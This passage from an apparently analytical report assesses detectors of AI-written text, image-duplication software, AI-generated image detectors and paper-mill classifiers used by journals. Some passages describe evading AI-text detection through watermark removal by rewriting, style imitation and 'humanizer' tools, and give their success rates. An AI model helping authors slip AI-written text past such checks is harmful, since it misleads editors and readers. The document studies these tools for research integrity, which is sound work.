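No other method offers an error rate that anyone can calculate in this way. But a journal would need the key from every AI company, and authors can run freely downloadable models that have no watermark. Replacing one word can also change the colour of the next, and rewriting the text with a second model removes nearly all of the watermark. Even a watermark that survived would not distinguish a permitted translation from an invented paper.

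### The cancer journals

Unlike outsiders, who can run a detector on published papers, a publisher can run one on everything it receives, including the papers it rejects. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, did this at ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), checking 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. They used Pangram, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

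They measured false positives on text from January 2021 to September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write a paper.

| Text | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) |
| Methods sections | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |
| Reviewer comments | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) |

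At the earlier error rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 26 of the 2024 abstracts, so about 99% of its 2,749 flags were probably correct. A correct flag means only that a model was used on the text. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish abstracts written by a model from those translated or edited by one, so their results do not show that AI wrote 23% of the abstracts.

The calculation also assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. *Lexical Diffusion* (Inooka, Yuki and Nishiguchi, 2026) found that words associated with AI had become more common in an ophthalmology journal, even in papers that disclosed no AI use. Some of these papers' authors may have used AI without saying so, and others may have picked up the vocabulary from what they read.

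In late 2023, the AACR banned reviewers from using AI. Flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then rose again, to an average of 87 a quarter in 2024. The initial fall was 26%, although Evanko and Di Natale describe it as more than 50%.

Editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before review if it had been flagged, wherever its authors worked. Weaker teams may use AI more, or editors may dislike its style, so this difference doesn't show that AI made the papers worse.

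### What authors disclose

The AACR required authors to disclose AI use, but Price, quoting *Nature*, reports that fewer than 25% did so. Other publishers have found low disclosure rates without running a detector. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted 1,431 disclosures (5.7%) among 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found 2,257 disclosures (2.7%) among 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals. The JAMA rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

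He and Bu found a far lower disclosure rate in published papers, about 0.1% (76 of 75,172 published since 2023). Part of the difference arises because they searched only the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals want the statement elsewhere, such as just before the references or in the cover letter. The BMJ and JAMA journals required a disclosure from every author at submission, so those journals' figures are a better guide to what authors will admit. Even in He and Bu's data, the rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

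Authors who don't disclose AI use may be hiding it, but many may not know what counts. For *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026) read the instructions of 32 medical journals, most of them orthopaedic. Of the 29 with a policy, 28 required disclosure, but they differed on where it should go. Kelly and colleagues cite a finding that a detector flagged 89.8% of 196 orthopaedic articles, while only 1.0% disclosed AI use. They doubt that deliberate concealment explains the whole gap and also suspect false positives. Their caution seems right, since a study by She found AI-written passages in only 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025.

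He and Bu also estimated that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. But they didn't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have any effect.

### Independent tests of accuracy

Pangram's developers report that, on their own test data, version 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human-written English texts, or about one in 24,000. The table gives false positive rates, the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, from tests by people outside the companies.

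| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Longer everyday texts | about 0% | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages, a third of them scientific | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews, 2017 or earlier | 0% | 1% | not tested |
| She | 1,000 biomedical papers, 2021 | 0% | not tested | not tested |

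*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, but not on scientific papers. The Decoder gives the study's figures for GPTZero and Originality.ai, two detectors that were much less reliable on very short texts. RoBERTa, the free detector in the same test, misclassified up to 78% of human-written text, according to a university summary of the study. An editor who uses a free online detector may therefore get results very different from those in the table.

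A detector that makes no errors in a small test may still make some in wider use. Zero errors in 306 abstracts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1%, and zero in 1,000 papers with a rate of up to 0.3%. Saha and colleagues also warn that the detectors' training data may have included old public texts labelled as human. The AACR's reviewer comments are especially valuable as a test because they were confidential, so Pangram is unlikely to have been trained on them. Pangram flagged only four of the 12,908 comments written before ChatGPT was released.

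Detectors also catch nearly all text that a model writes from a simple request, but they do worse when the user puts more effort into the prompt. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI showed models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. On scientific writing, Pangram missed 25% of these imitations, GPTZero 24% and Originality.ai 29%.

The evidence on "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to evade detection, is mixed. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written abstracts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, and the detectors Pangram and GPTZero then each missed about 96% or more. When Saha and colleagues used the same company's product on AI-written reviews, Pangram still labelled 45% "AI" and 48% "mixed". The two teams tested different versions of Pangram on different kinds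 of text, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, editors shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence that a person wrote the paper.

### Human text that a model has polished

Most journals allow authors to write a draft and then ask a model to improve the English. This is probably also the most common way authors use AI, since 87% of the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing. Yet estimates of how often a detector flags such text range from 0% to 80%.

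Saha and colleagues told models to correct the grammar, flow and clarity of old human reviews without changing their content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and another 22% "mixed", while GPTZero labelled 3.4% "AI" and another 86% "mixed". An editor who used GPTZero and treated "mixed" as a violation would therefore accuse nearly nine in ten reviewers who had polished their text this way. For unpolished text, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but that false positives rose sharply when "mixed" also counted.

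Karr and colleagues found far higher rates after asking Gemini 3 Flash to refine published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined older abstracts and 80% of the refined recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues call this refinement a stand-in for editing that follows journals' guidelines. But they asked the model for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes, and many editors would call that rewriting.

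NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, reported that the detector Pangram flagged none of its test passages after a model had proofread, restructured or translated them. The test used only ten passages of 100 words each, so for any one kind of editing, the result is compatible with a true flag rate of up to 26%.

The amount of rewriting probably explains much of this range. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper to the prompt, left out the instruction to preserve the content and allowed extra length, the models added new points to the reviews. Pangram then labelled around 20% of these reviews "AI". An author who wants only polishing can tell the model to add nothing and then compare the result with the original.

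Text that a person drafted and AI only polished can still receive a high AI score. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes *Nature*'s test of an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario had written the draft, used AI only to polish it and edited it again afterwards. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI, and version 4 scored it 96%. The percentage reflects how many segments of the text resemble AI writing, but an editor could easily misread it as the share of the work that AI did. Turnitin's detector also struggled with partly AI-written essays in a test of 81 essays reported by Luckhurst (2026) in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, although it flagged no fully human essay.

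### Which authors get flagged

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English writers. Doğan and Doğan still cite this as a reason to distrust detectors. The finding was serious for the tools of that time, many of which relied on how predictable the text was, but it doesn't describe the best current ones. Even if all 40 of the AACR's false flags on early abstracts had fallen on authors from non-English-speaking countries, and these authors had written only a third of the submissions, their false positive rate would have been only 0.65%.

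The evidence from Africa is weaker. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports another blogger's test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, although some may have been in its training data.

Authors who write in a second language are still more likely to be flagged, because they use AI more. She found AI-written passages in 32% of 2025 papers from South Korean institutions, 26% from Chinese ones and 7.4% from American ones. At the AACR, authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI. A journal that treats every flag as misconduct would penalise second-language writers most, even if its detector never flagged unassisted human text.

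Flag rates also differ by field. Karr and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 27% of unaltered theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2% of those in chemistry. They attribute the difference partly to the long, academic words common in the humanities. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so style alone is unlikely to explain it. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, although He and Bu estimated that AI use grew faster in the physical sciences than in the social sciences.

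### How many innocent authors a journal would flag

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions a year and checks them all. If nobody used AI, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 10 papers, one with a rate of 1% would flag 100, and one with a rate of 5% would flag 500. The next table shows what happens if models wrote some of the papers and the detector catches 90% of those.

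| False positive rate | Innocent authors flagged, if AI wrote 2,000 papers | Predictive value | Innocent authors flagged, if AI wrote 200 papers | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 99.6% | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 80 | 96% | 98 | 65% |
| 5% | 400 | 82% | 490 | 27% |

The best current detectors are probably close to the top row for text that people wrote without help. But if 3,000 of the innocent authors had polished their drafts with AI, as the journal allowed, the detector would flag about 90 of them at the 3% rate that Saha and colleagues found, and 1,920 at the 64% rate that Karr and colleagues found for older abstracts. A vendor's false positive rate on unassisted text is therefore a poor guide to how many authors the detector will wrongly flag at a journal that permits polishing.

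### What an editor can do with a flag

A detector's flag is a fair reason for an editor to ask the author which tools they used and for what, and then compare the answer with the journal's rules. Drafts and version histories are better evidence than a second detector, and Pangram itself recommends checking them. According to 张, the AACR questioned a reviewer about a flagged report, and the reviewer admitted using AI. Doğan and Doğan add that a journal should tell authors when it uses a detector and let them contest the result. Because manuscripts are confidential, the journal also needs the detector's owner to agree not to keep them, as Pangram did with NeurIPS.

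NeurIPS went much further in June 2026. Its track for position papers, which argue for a view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers screened the 969 submissions with Pangram, a detector that splits a text into windows and scores each one. At its default settings, it flagged every window in 28% of the submissions. The organisers then switched to smaller windows of about 100 words, so that one AI-written sentence would not cause a whole page to be flagged. They desk-rejected 178 papers, normally without appeal, and for 123 others they asked authors to prove their own contribution with a version history.

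There were good reasons to trust the scores. When the organisers ran Pangram's default settings on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, no paper had even half its text flagged. Saha and colleagues also point out that errors on single windows rarely add up to a high score for a whole paper. If a detector wrongly flagged each window 3% of the time, and the errors were independent, its chance of flagging at least half of 20 windows would be less than one in ten billion. But the errors may not be independent, because one person wrote all 20 windows in one style.

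One of the NeurIPS rules was unfair. The conference normally required a detector score of at least 80% or 90% to reject a paper, but it rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% because their authors had declared no AI use or had made no declaration. Authors whom the detector has wrongly flagged will truthfully declare no AI use, so the lower threshold applied to the people who most needed protection, and they had no appeal.

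### Whether to check at all

A journal that bans AI writing needs a way to enforce the ban. Where AI writing is permitted, people disagree about whether detection is worthwhile. Kelly and colleagues want journals to test detectors and screen every submission before review, mainly to protect research integrity. The NeurIPS organisers argue that authors who submit AI-written text shift the work of checking it to reviewers, who cannot tell whether the authors have verified every line.

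Doğan and Doğan would rely on clear rules and editors' judgement, and use detectors as a preliminary screen at most. She thinks the present disclosure system is failing, but doubts that journals want to police their authors and asks what the penalty should be. Requiring an author to rewrite a sound paper in worse English does not improve the paper.

The case against routine checks is stronger at journals that permit AI writing. A flag there can reveal a missing disclosure, but it can't show whether the results are true, and detectors don't flag false claims written without AI. Detectors are more useful to such a journal for estimating how many of its authors use AI, because a few errors hardly change the total and no individual is accused. To learn what individual authors did, the journal could start with a submission form, suggested by Kelly and colleagues, that lists specific uses of AI,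 from correcting grammar to analysing data, and that every author signs.

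## Checking images for duplication and manipulation

Much of the evidence in biology and medicine papers is photographic. Micrographs show cells or tissue through a microscope, and western blots show proteins as dark bands, which are darker when there is more of the protein. Repeating a sentence from an old methods section does little harm, but presenting one photograph as the result of two experiments leaves at least one of them without evidence. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Future of Image Integrity in Scientific Research* (2024) reports that image manipulation featured in 68% of the misconduct cases that the US Office of Research Integrity opened in 2007 and 2008, up from about 2.5% in 1989 and 1990.

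### What counts as a problem

The usual classification of image duplication comes from *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016). Elisabeth Bik looked through 20,621 papers by eye, her two co-authors checked every suspicious figure, and about 4% of the papers had a problem that all three agreed on.

In a simple duplication, the same image appears twice with different labels. In a repositioned duplication, two images overlap, or one is a rotated or cropped version of the other, so they must show the same specimen despite their different labels. In an altered duplication, someone has changed the image itself, for example by copying cells to another part of the image or moving a band within a blot. Researchers call copying within a single image "copy-move" forgery.

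Some repetition is legitimate. A large experiment may compare several treatments with one untreated control, and the authors can show the control image each time if the caption explains the reuse. Journals also look for problems that a search for duplicates does not find, such as unmarked joins between pieces of different blots, or brightening only part of an image.

### How the software finds a match

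The program first extracts the figures from the manuscript and cuts them into panels, since one figure may contain a dozen photographs. It then has to recognise matching panels even if someone has rotated, cropped or recoloured one of them. Comparing pixels directly would fail, because rotating an image by even a few degrees moves nearly every pixel.

One common solution is to find distinctive points in each panel, such as a place where three cells meet, and describe the area around each point in numbers. The program measures each area relative to the point's own size and direction, so the numbers hardly change when the image is enlarged or rotated. The numbers also record which spots are lighter than their neighbours, and this usually survives a change of colour or contrast. If forty points in one panel match forty in another, and the same rotation and shift would line up all forty pairs,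 the two panels almost certainly show the same thing.

A neural network can also learn from examples how to compare panels. *Learning to identify image manipulations in scientific publications* (2021) describes a Siamese network, which runs both panels through the same network and classifies them as duplicates if the results are close enough.

A paper with 60 panels has 1,770 pairs of panels to compare. Checking the same panels against published work takes far more comparisons. Proofig, one of the two best-known products, advertises a collection of more than 180 million images. As with text matching, the software can find only published work that is in its index.

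Biomedical images are harder to compare than ordinary photographs. *Copy-Move Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2024) points out that many copy-move detection methods grew out of programs for recognising objects in ordinary photographs, whereas a forger may duplicate a patch of background tissue. Blots are also difficult because two unrelated bands can look like the same dark smear.

A person therefore has to check the matches. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) does this. After Imagetwin, Proofig's main competitor, flagged a match, a specialist inspected it, then laid one image over the other in Photoshop and subtracted them, which turns identical areas black. The society contacted authors only about matches that passed all three checks.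 During the society's trial, Imagetwin worked on photographs, micrographs and blots but not on graphs or drawings. Proofig now claims, in *Image Duplication Detection*, to cover graphs and charts as well.

### The cancer journals' trial

The most informative trial took place at nine journals of the American Association for Cancer Research between January 2021 and May 2022. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that 1,367 of the 2,220 research manuscripts that came close to acceptance had images suitable for checking. An editor ran these through Proofig, discarded the matches that looked false, and sent the authors a report on the rest.

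The editors queried 207 manuscripts. The images in 12 turned out not to be duplicates, leaving 195 manuscripts with real duplications, or 14% of all those checked. Authors said that the duplication was unintentional in 131 manuscripts and that they had repeated the image on purpose for presentation in 58. For five others, they gave no explanation or said they were still investigating, and all five were withdrawn or rejected. In the other cases of real duplication, the authors changed the paper. The published categories of explanation cover only 194 of the 195 manuscripts.

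About 94% of the queries were therefore correct, but this figure reflects the software and an editor working together. Evanko does not report how many matches the editors discarded before writing to anyone, so the software's own rate of false flags is unknown. The number of duplications it missed is also unknown.

Five editors also checked 27 manuscripts twice, first by eye and then with the software. By eye they took an average of 8 minutes per manuscript and found 5 duplications in 3 manuscripts. With the software they took 4.4 minutes and found 11 duplications in 8 manuscripts. The editors had already seen the figures when they began the second check, which may have made it faster but could hardly explain why they found more than twice as many duplications. However, 27 manuscripts is a small sample.

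### One reader against Imagetwin

Sholto David, a biologist who looks for faulty images in published papers, ran a larger comparison on the journal *Toxicology Reports*. He checked the 715 papers that contained relevant images, first by eye and then with Imagetwin (David, 2023, *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports*). He found inappropriate duplications in 115 papers (16%), including 41 that he had missed by eye. The first check had therefore found only 64% of the known cases, even though David was experienced and was looking for nothing else.

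The software also missed some papers, but it is less clear how many. Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* quotes a report in *Nature* that David had identified 63 papers by eye and that the software found almost all of them, at two to three times David's speed. But subtracting the 41 papers that only the software found from the total of 115 leaves 74 for David, not 63. The numbers would fit if David and the software both found 63 papers and David alone found another 11, in which case the software found about 90% of the known cases.

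Two reviewers of David's preprint, *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, objected that one person had made every judgement at both steps, and asked for more information about false positives. Both criticisms are fair. David decided which of the software's matches counted, and without the number of false positives, editors cannot estimate how much of their time these would take.

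A proper test would need a large set of papers in which every duplication was already known. *Rescind* (2026), which introduces a collection of 600,000 artificially manipulated biomedical images, says that a shortage of good public data has held back such evaluations. Until such a test is done, editors should be sceptical of vendors' figures. Proofig advertises that roughly one in three manuscripts has image problems, about twice the proportion that the cancer journals queried.

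### Mistakes and fraud

Most of the duplications that journals find before publication are probably honest mistakes. One project can produce hundreds of image files that look nearly alike, and nobody can tell from a picture of liver cells which dose the animal received. At the ASM's journals, the most common causes were placeholder images authors forgot to replace and control images they reused on purpose. Other causes included mislabelled folders and errors in assembling figures.

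Authors' explanations are weak evidence, since someone who had faked a figure would also call it a mistake. The outcomes of the ASM's year-long trial are more convincing. Of the 2,627 manuscripts screened, 410 had image problems, and the society asked for the original data when it thought this necessary. Only 12 cases needed a discussion with the journal's editors. In six of these, the paper lost its acceptance because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or could not produce the data. In three others, the authors had to repeat an experiment.

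Manipulation appears more common in published papers. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that about half the problematic papers in Bik's 2016 survey showed signs of intentional manipulation, and David found altered images in 24 of the 115 papers from *Toxicology Reports*. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a review of research on a type of brain haemorrhage, argues that such duplications indicate either deliberate manipulation or a complete failure to oversee the data. The cancer and microbiology journals checked mostly manuscripts that reviewers had already approved, so their authors may be more careful than average, and a journal that attracts paper mills should expect a higher share of fraud.

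The type of duplication is a better guide to intent than the number of matches. *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* treats simple duplications as most likely errors and misleading alterations as most likely intentional. It is much easier to accidentally insert the wrong file than to accidentally clone one cell across a slide.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplication in 248 manuscripts, which is 9.4% of the 2,627 they screened and 3.9% of all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, some of which had no images to screen. They conclude that duplication has not become more common because the 3.9% is close to the 3.8% in Bik's survey. That comparison is faulty because Bik's survey covered only papers found with the search term "Western blot", so 9.4% is the fairer figure to compare. The higher rate may only mean, however, that software finds duplications that a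 reader misses.

### Why checking before acceptance costs less

Image problems are easier to fix before publication, when an author can usually send a corrected figure within days. After publication, the journal may have to contact authors who have changed jobs, look for ten-year-old data, involve a university and publish a correction or retraction. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) found that each problem at the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* took an average of six hours of staff time after publication and 30 minutes before it. Later figures from the American Society for Microbiology are an average of 1.5 hours before publication and a maximum of ten hours after it, so the two are not directly comparable.

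A journal has to screen every manuscript to find the few with problems, so the saving is smaller than it appears from these figures. At 4.4 minutes each, screening the cancer journals' 1,367 manuscripts would take about 100 hours. Resolving the 195 duplications would add between 98 hours, at 30 minutes each, and 293 hours, at 1.5 hours each. If readers had reported all 195 after publication, resolving them at six hours each would have taken 1,170 hours. Leaving aside the price of the software, screening would therefore save staff time if readers would otherwise have reported more than about a sixth of the cases at the faster rate, or a third at the slower one.

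Many duplications never get reported, and journals are slow to act on those that do. Bik reported 782 papers to journals in 2015. According to the slides for Bik's talk *How I started my science integrity career*, journals had corrected or retracted 35% of them by 2020 and 59% by 2025. Screening spares readers those years of relying on a faulty figure. Duplicated images can also cost institutions a lot of money. Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing* reports that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle a lawsuit David brought after finding duplicated images in its research.

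The ASM first screened manuscripts after accepting them, then moved the check to the revision stage so that it would not have to revoke acceptances. In November, Hansen (2026) announced in *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe* that Proofig would be available inside ScholarOne Manuscripts, which journals use to handle submissions. This should make it easier to screen papers on arrival, but journals would then also spend time checking manuscripts that they were going to reject anyway.

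Large publishers reveal little about what their image checks find. Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* page reports 1,535 retractions in the first half of 2026, more than the 1,462 in all of 2025, but it does not give the number that involved images.

### Images generated by AI

A duplication search can only find images, or parts of images, that appear more than once. A forger can use an image generator to make a new blot or micrograph for every experiment in a paper, so the search has no earlier image to match.

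Detecting AI-generated images requires a different kind of program, usually a classifier trained on real and generated images. Many generators build an image from a smaller grid of values and enlarge it, which can leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. Some detectors check for these relationships directly, and others for faint repeating patterns in the image's frequencies. A third approach uses a general vision model to turn the whole image into a list of numbers and learns which numbers are typical of generated images.

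These traces are much less reliable in scientific figures than in ordinary photographs. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on diagrams and experimental figures made with recent image generators from Google and OpenAI. *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on synthetic western blots that people had inspected for realism. Four detectors appear in both studies.

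| Detector | AI-made figures caught (Hu) | Real figures wrongly flagged (Hu) | Synthetic blots caught (Shao) | Real laboratory blots wrongly flagged (Shao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1% | 0% | 19% | 34% |
| UnivFD | 8% | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| NPR | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| FatFormer | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Effort wrongly flagged none of the real figures in one study but a third of the real blots in the other. In the second study, it flagged a higher proportion of real blots than synthetic ones. Shao and colleagues explain that real blots often have smooth backgrounds and blurred edges, which a program trained on ordinary photographs may mistake for signs of AI.

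Training a detector on scientific figures helps a great deal, but mainly with figures from generators included in the training data. After Hu and colleagues trained the detector Effort on figures from Google's and OpenAI's generators, it detected about 94% of the AI-made figures and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. At those rates, if one figure in a hundred were AI-made, only just over a third of the flagged figures would be AI-made. When they trained it on Google-generated figures alone, it detected 98% of those but only 28% of OpenAI's.

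Compression also makes detection harder, because saving a figure as a JPEG discards some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Light compression cut the average accuracy of the fully trained Effort detector from 96% to 72%, compared with the 67% it would have scored by labelling every figure as fake.

Detectors designed for blots did not do much better in the tests by Shao and colleagues. One, run in 120 configurations, had a median accuracy of 49.5%, when guessing would give 50%. Proofig and Imagetwin flagged none of a small sample of the synthetic blots as AI-generated. Shao and colleagues made the blots themselves, and blots from a common commercial generator might be easier to detect. Their three expert judges missed 81% of the synthetic blots, but without knowing how often the judges suspected real ones, it is hard to say how well they could tell the two apart.

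Bik, who uses both commercial products, gives a similar account in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). Bik finds them very helpful for scanning large numbers of papers for reused images, but "not currently very reliable" on AI-generated images. Bik also warns that they may flag low-contrast images from older papers.

Editors would still need to use judgement even if they had a perfect detector. In the same article, the computer scientist Jinjin Gu points out that a researcher may take a real photograph and then use AI to remove noise or sharpen it, so the question of whether the image is "AI-generated" has no clear answer. Editors also can't judge an image only by whether AI was used, since a disclosed AI illustration may be legitimate and a photograph edited by conventional means may mislead.

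Gu recommends checking where an image came from and never accusing anyone based on a detector's result alone. An editor can ask for the uncropped blots and original microscope files, preferably from every author at submission so that the request implies no suspicion. Faking a complete set of consistent files takes more work than faking one panel, but Bik already worries that AI can produce convincing datasets as well as photographs.

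## Spotting paper mills and invented references

Paper mills make money by producing many papers and save work by repeating themselves, so publishers have a better chance of noticing a mill when they compare many submissions. An editor who checks one manuscript at a time may find nothing wrong with a mill's paper, since its wording may be original and its figures new.

### How a paper mill works

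A paper mill writes manuscripts, often with invented data, sells places on the author list and submits the papers for its customers. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 such papers and closed 19 journals in two years.

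Paper mills probably use templates to work quickly. With a few substitutions, a mill can turn an article about one gene in liver cancer into an article about another gene in stomach cancer, and the two may share sentences, layouts and figure captions. Some mill papers also name the wrong materials, such as a DNA sequence that does not match the gene under study.

Paper mills sell authorship of the same paper to people who have never worked together. Abalkina found that one Russian mill had sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. Mills also cite their own earlier papers, perhaps because some clients pay for citations, so a reference list may include papers unrelated to the subject. Other signs of a mill are a missing ethics statement or an email address that matches neither the author's name nor institution.

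A mill may send the same manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it. Some mills may bribe editors, so publishers have good reason to screen submissions centrally as well as at each journal.

### Combining weak signals

Most of these signs also appear in honest papers. Plenty of researchers use a private email address, for example. Screening software therefore combines several signs, and the simplest way to do this is with odds:

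new odds = old odds × (share of mill papers with the sign ÷ share of genuine papers with the sign)

Suppose that 3% of a journal's submissions come from mills, so the odds that any one manuscript did are 3 to 97. If 60% of mill papers and 20% of genuine ones have a private email address, finding one triples the odds, but the probability that the paper came from a mill is still only 8%. If the manuscript also has a group of irrelevant references, which appear in, say, 30% of mill papers and 2% of genuine ones, the odds rise another fifteenfold and the probability reaches 58%, which would justify a closer look but not a rejection.

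Multiplying like this assumes that the signs occur independently, but they may not. A small hospital without its own email system may also have no ethics office, so a genuine paper from there would show two signs for one innocent reason. The calculation would then overstate the case against the paper.

### The STM Integrity Hub

Publishers can run many such checks through the Integrity Hub, a shared service of STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers. The hub was screening more than 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen (2024). STM's fact sheets give later figures (STM, 2025, 2026).

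| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Publishers using the Hub in their workflow | more than 35 | more than 50 |
| Screening tools | 15 | 20 |
| Submissions intercepted each month as suspected mill papers | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Screening grew by 60%, but the number of interceptions stayed the same, so the share intercepted fell from about 0.8% to 0.5%. The newer publishers may attract fewer mills, or the mills may have become better at avoiding the tools. It's also possible that STM hasn't updated the number of interceptions, since the data in the June 2026 sheet are still dated September 2025. STM doesn't say how many of the 1,000 interceptions turned out to be mill papers, or how many mill papers the Hub missed.

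The Hub's most distinctive check is for duplicate submissions, which ordinary text matching misses while both papers are still under review. The Hub compares manuscripts on the publishers' behalf. It needs both copies to detect a duplicate, so the check works much better when more publishers take part. If the participating journals receive 30% of all manuscripts and authors choose journals at random, the Hub will have both copies of only 9% of duplicate pairs. If they receive 60%, that rises to 36%.

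In *A community-driven boost for research integrity* (Cafolla, 2024), an article on Elsevier's website, the Hub's director reported that 12 publishers were using this check on 35,000 manuscripts a month. About 1% of submissions were duplicates. The check originally compared only details such as titles and abstracts, which a mill can quickly rewrite, so Elsevier donated a program that compares full texts.

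A duplicate submission is strong evidence that an author broke the rules, but weaker evidence of a mill. Respondents to an STM survey thought about half of duplicates came from mills. Some of the others presumably came from impatient authors. An editor should also check whether the other journal had already rejected the paper, because authors are allowed to submit a rejected paper elsewhere.

### A classifier for cancer papers

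The most detailed test of a mill detector is a study by Scancar and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in January 2026. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is good at sorting text into categories. Their data consisted of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to mills and 2,202 papers that they presumed genuine. They trained and tuned the model on most of these papers and kept 551 for testing.

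The model uses only the title and abstract. It estimates how likely each sentence is to come from a mill paper, then averages the results. Scancar and colleagues set the threshold to favour specificity. They also tested the model on papers that independent image experts had listed as suspected mill products.

| Test | Mill papers flagged | Presumed genuine papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
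| Image experts' list | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

They then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022, it passed 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. The model flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers but under 2% of epidemiology papers.

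A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. Scancar and colleagues say that it is not a finding of misconduct. They estimate that about 70% of flags would be right if 10% of cancer papers came from mills and the model performed as in its tests, but this doesn't quite fit their own results. With 10% of papers from mills and the error rates from the test on retracted papers, the model would have flagged 12.6% of the literature, but it flagged 9.9%. With those error rates, a flag rate of 9.9% implies that 6.7% of papers came from mills and 59% of flags were right. With the error rates from the image experts' list, it implies that 10.4% of papers came from mills and 92% of flags were right.

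Even that wide range may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the presumed genuine papers were typical of honest cancer research.

### What the classifier may have learned instead

The presumed genuine papers were far from typical. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prestigious journals, such as *Cell*. Another 600 were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 came from Chinese institutions, all published in those four journals. The mill papers came largely from China, and many were about microRNAs or lung cancer. A model could therefore separate the two groups quite well by recognising features common to ordinary Chinese papers on microRNAs, even if it had learned nothing about fabrication.

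The results by country make this a serious concern. The model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers, 20% of Iranian ones and 2% of American ones. Paper mills sell heavily to Chinese authors, so some of the difference is surely real, but the study can't show how much.

Of the mill papers that the model missed, 90% had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. Scancar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not flagging Chinese papers too readily. But the 47% includes the presumed genuine papers. If few of those were Chinese, as in the training data, then around 90% of all the mill papers in the test must have been Chinese, and the model would have missed Chinese mill papers about as often as other mill papers. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the model flags honest Chinese papers, and an even split of the data would have put only about 13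 of those in the test on retracted papers.

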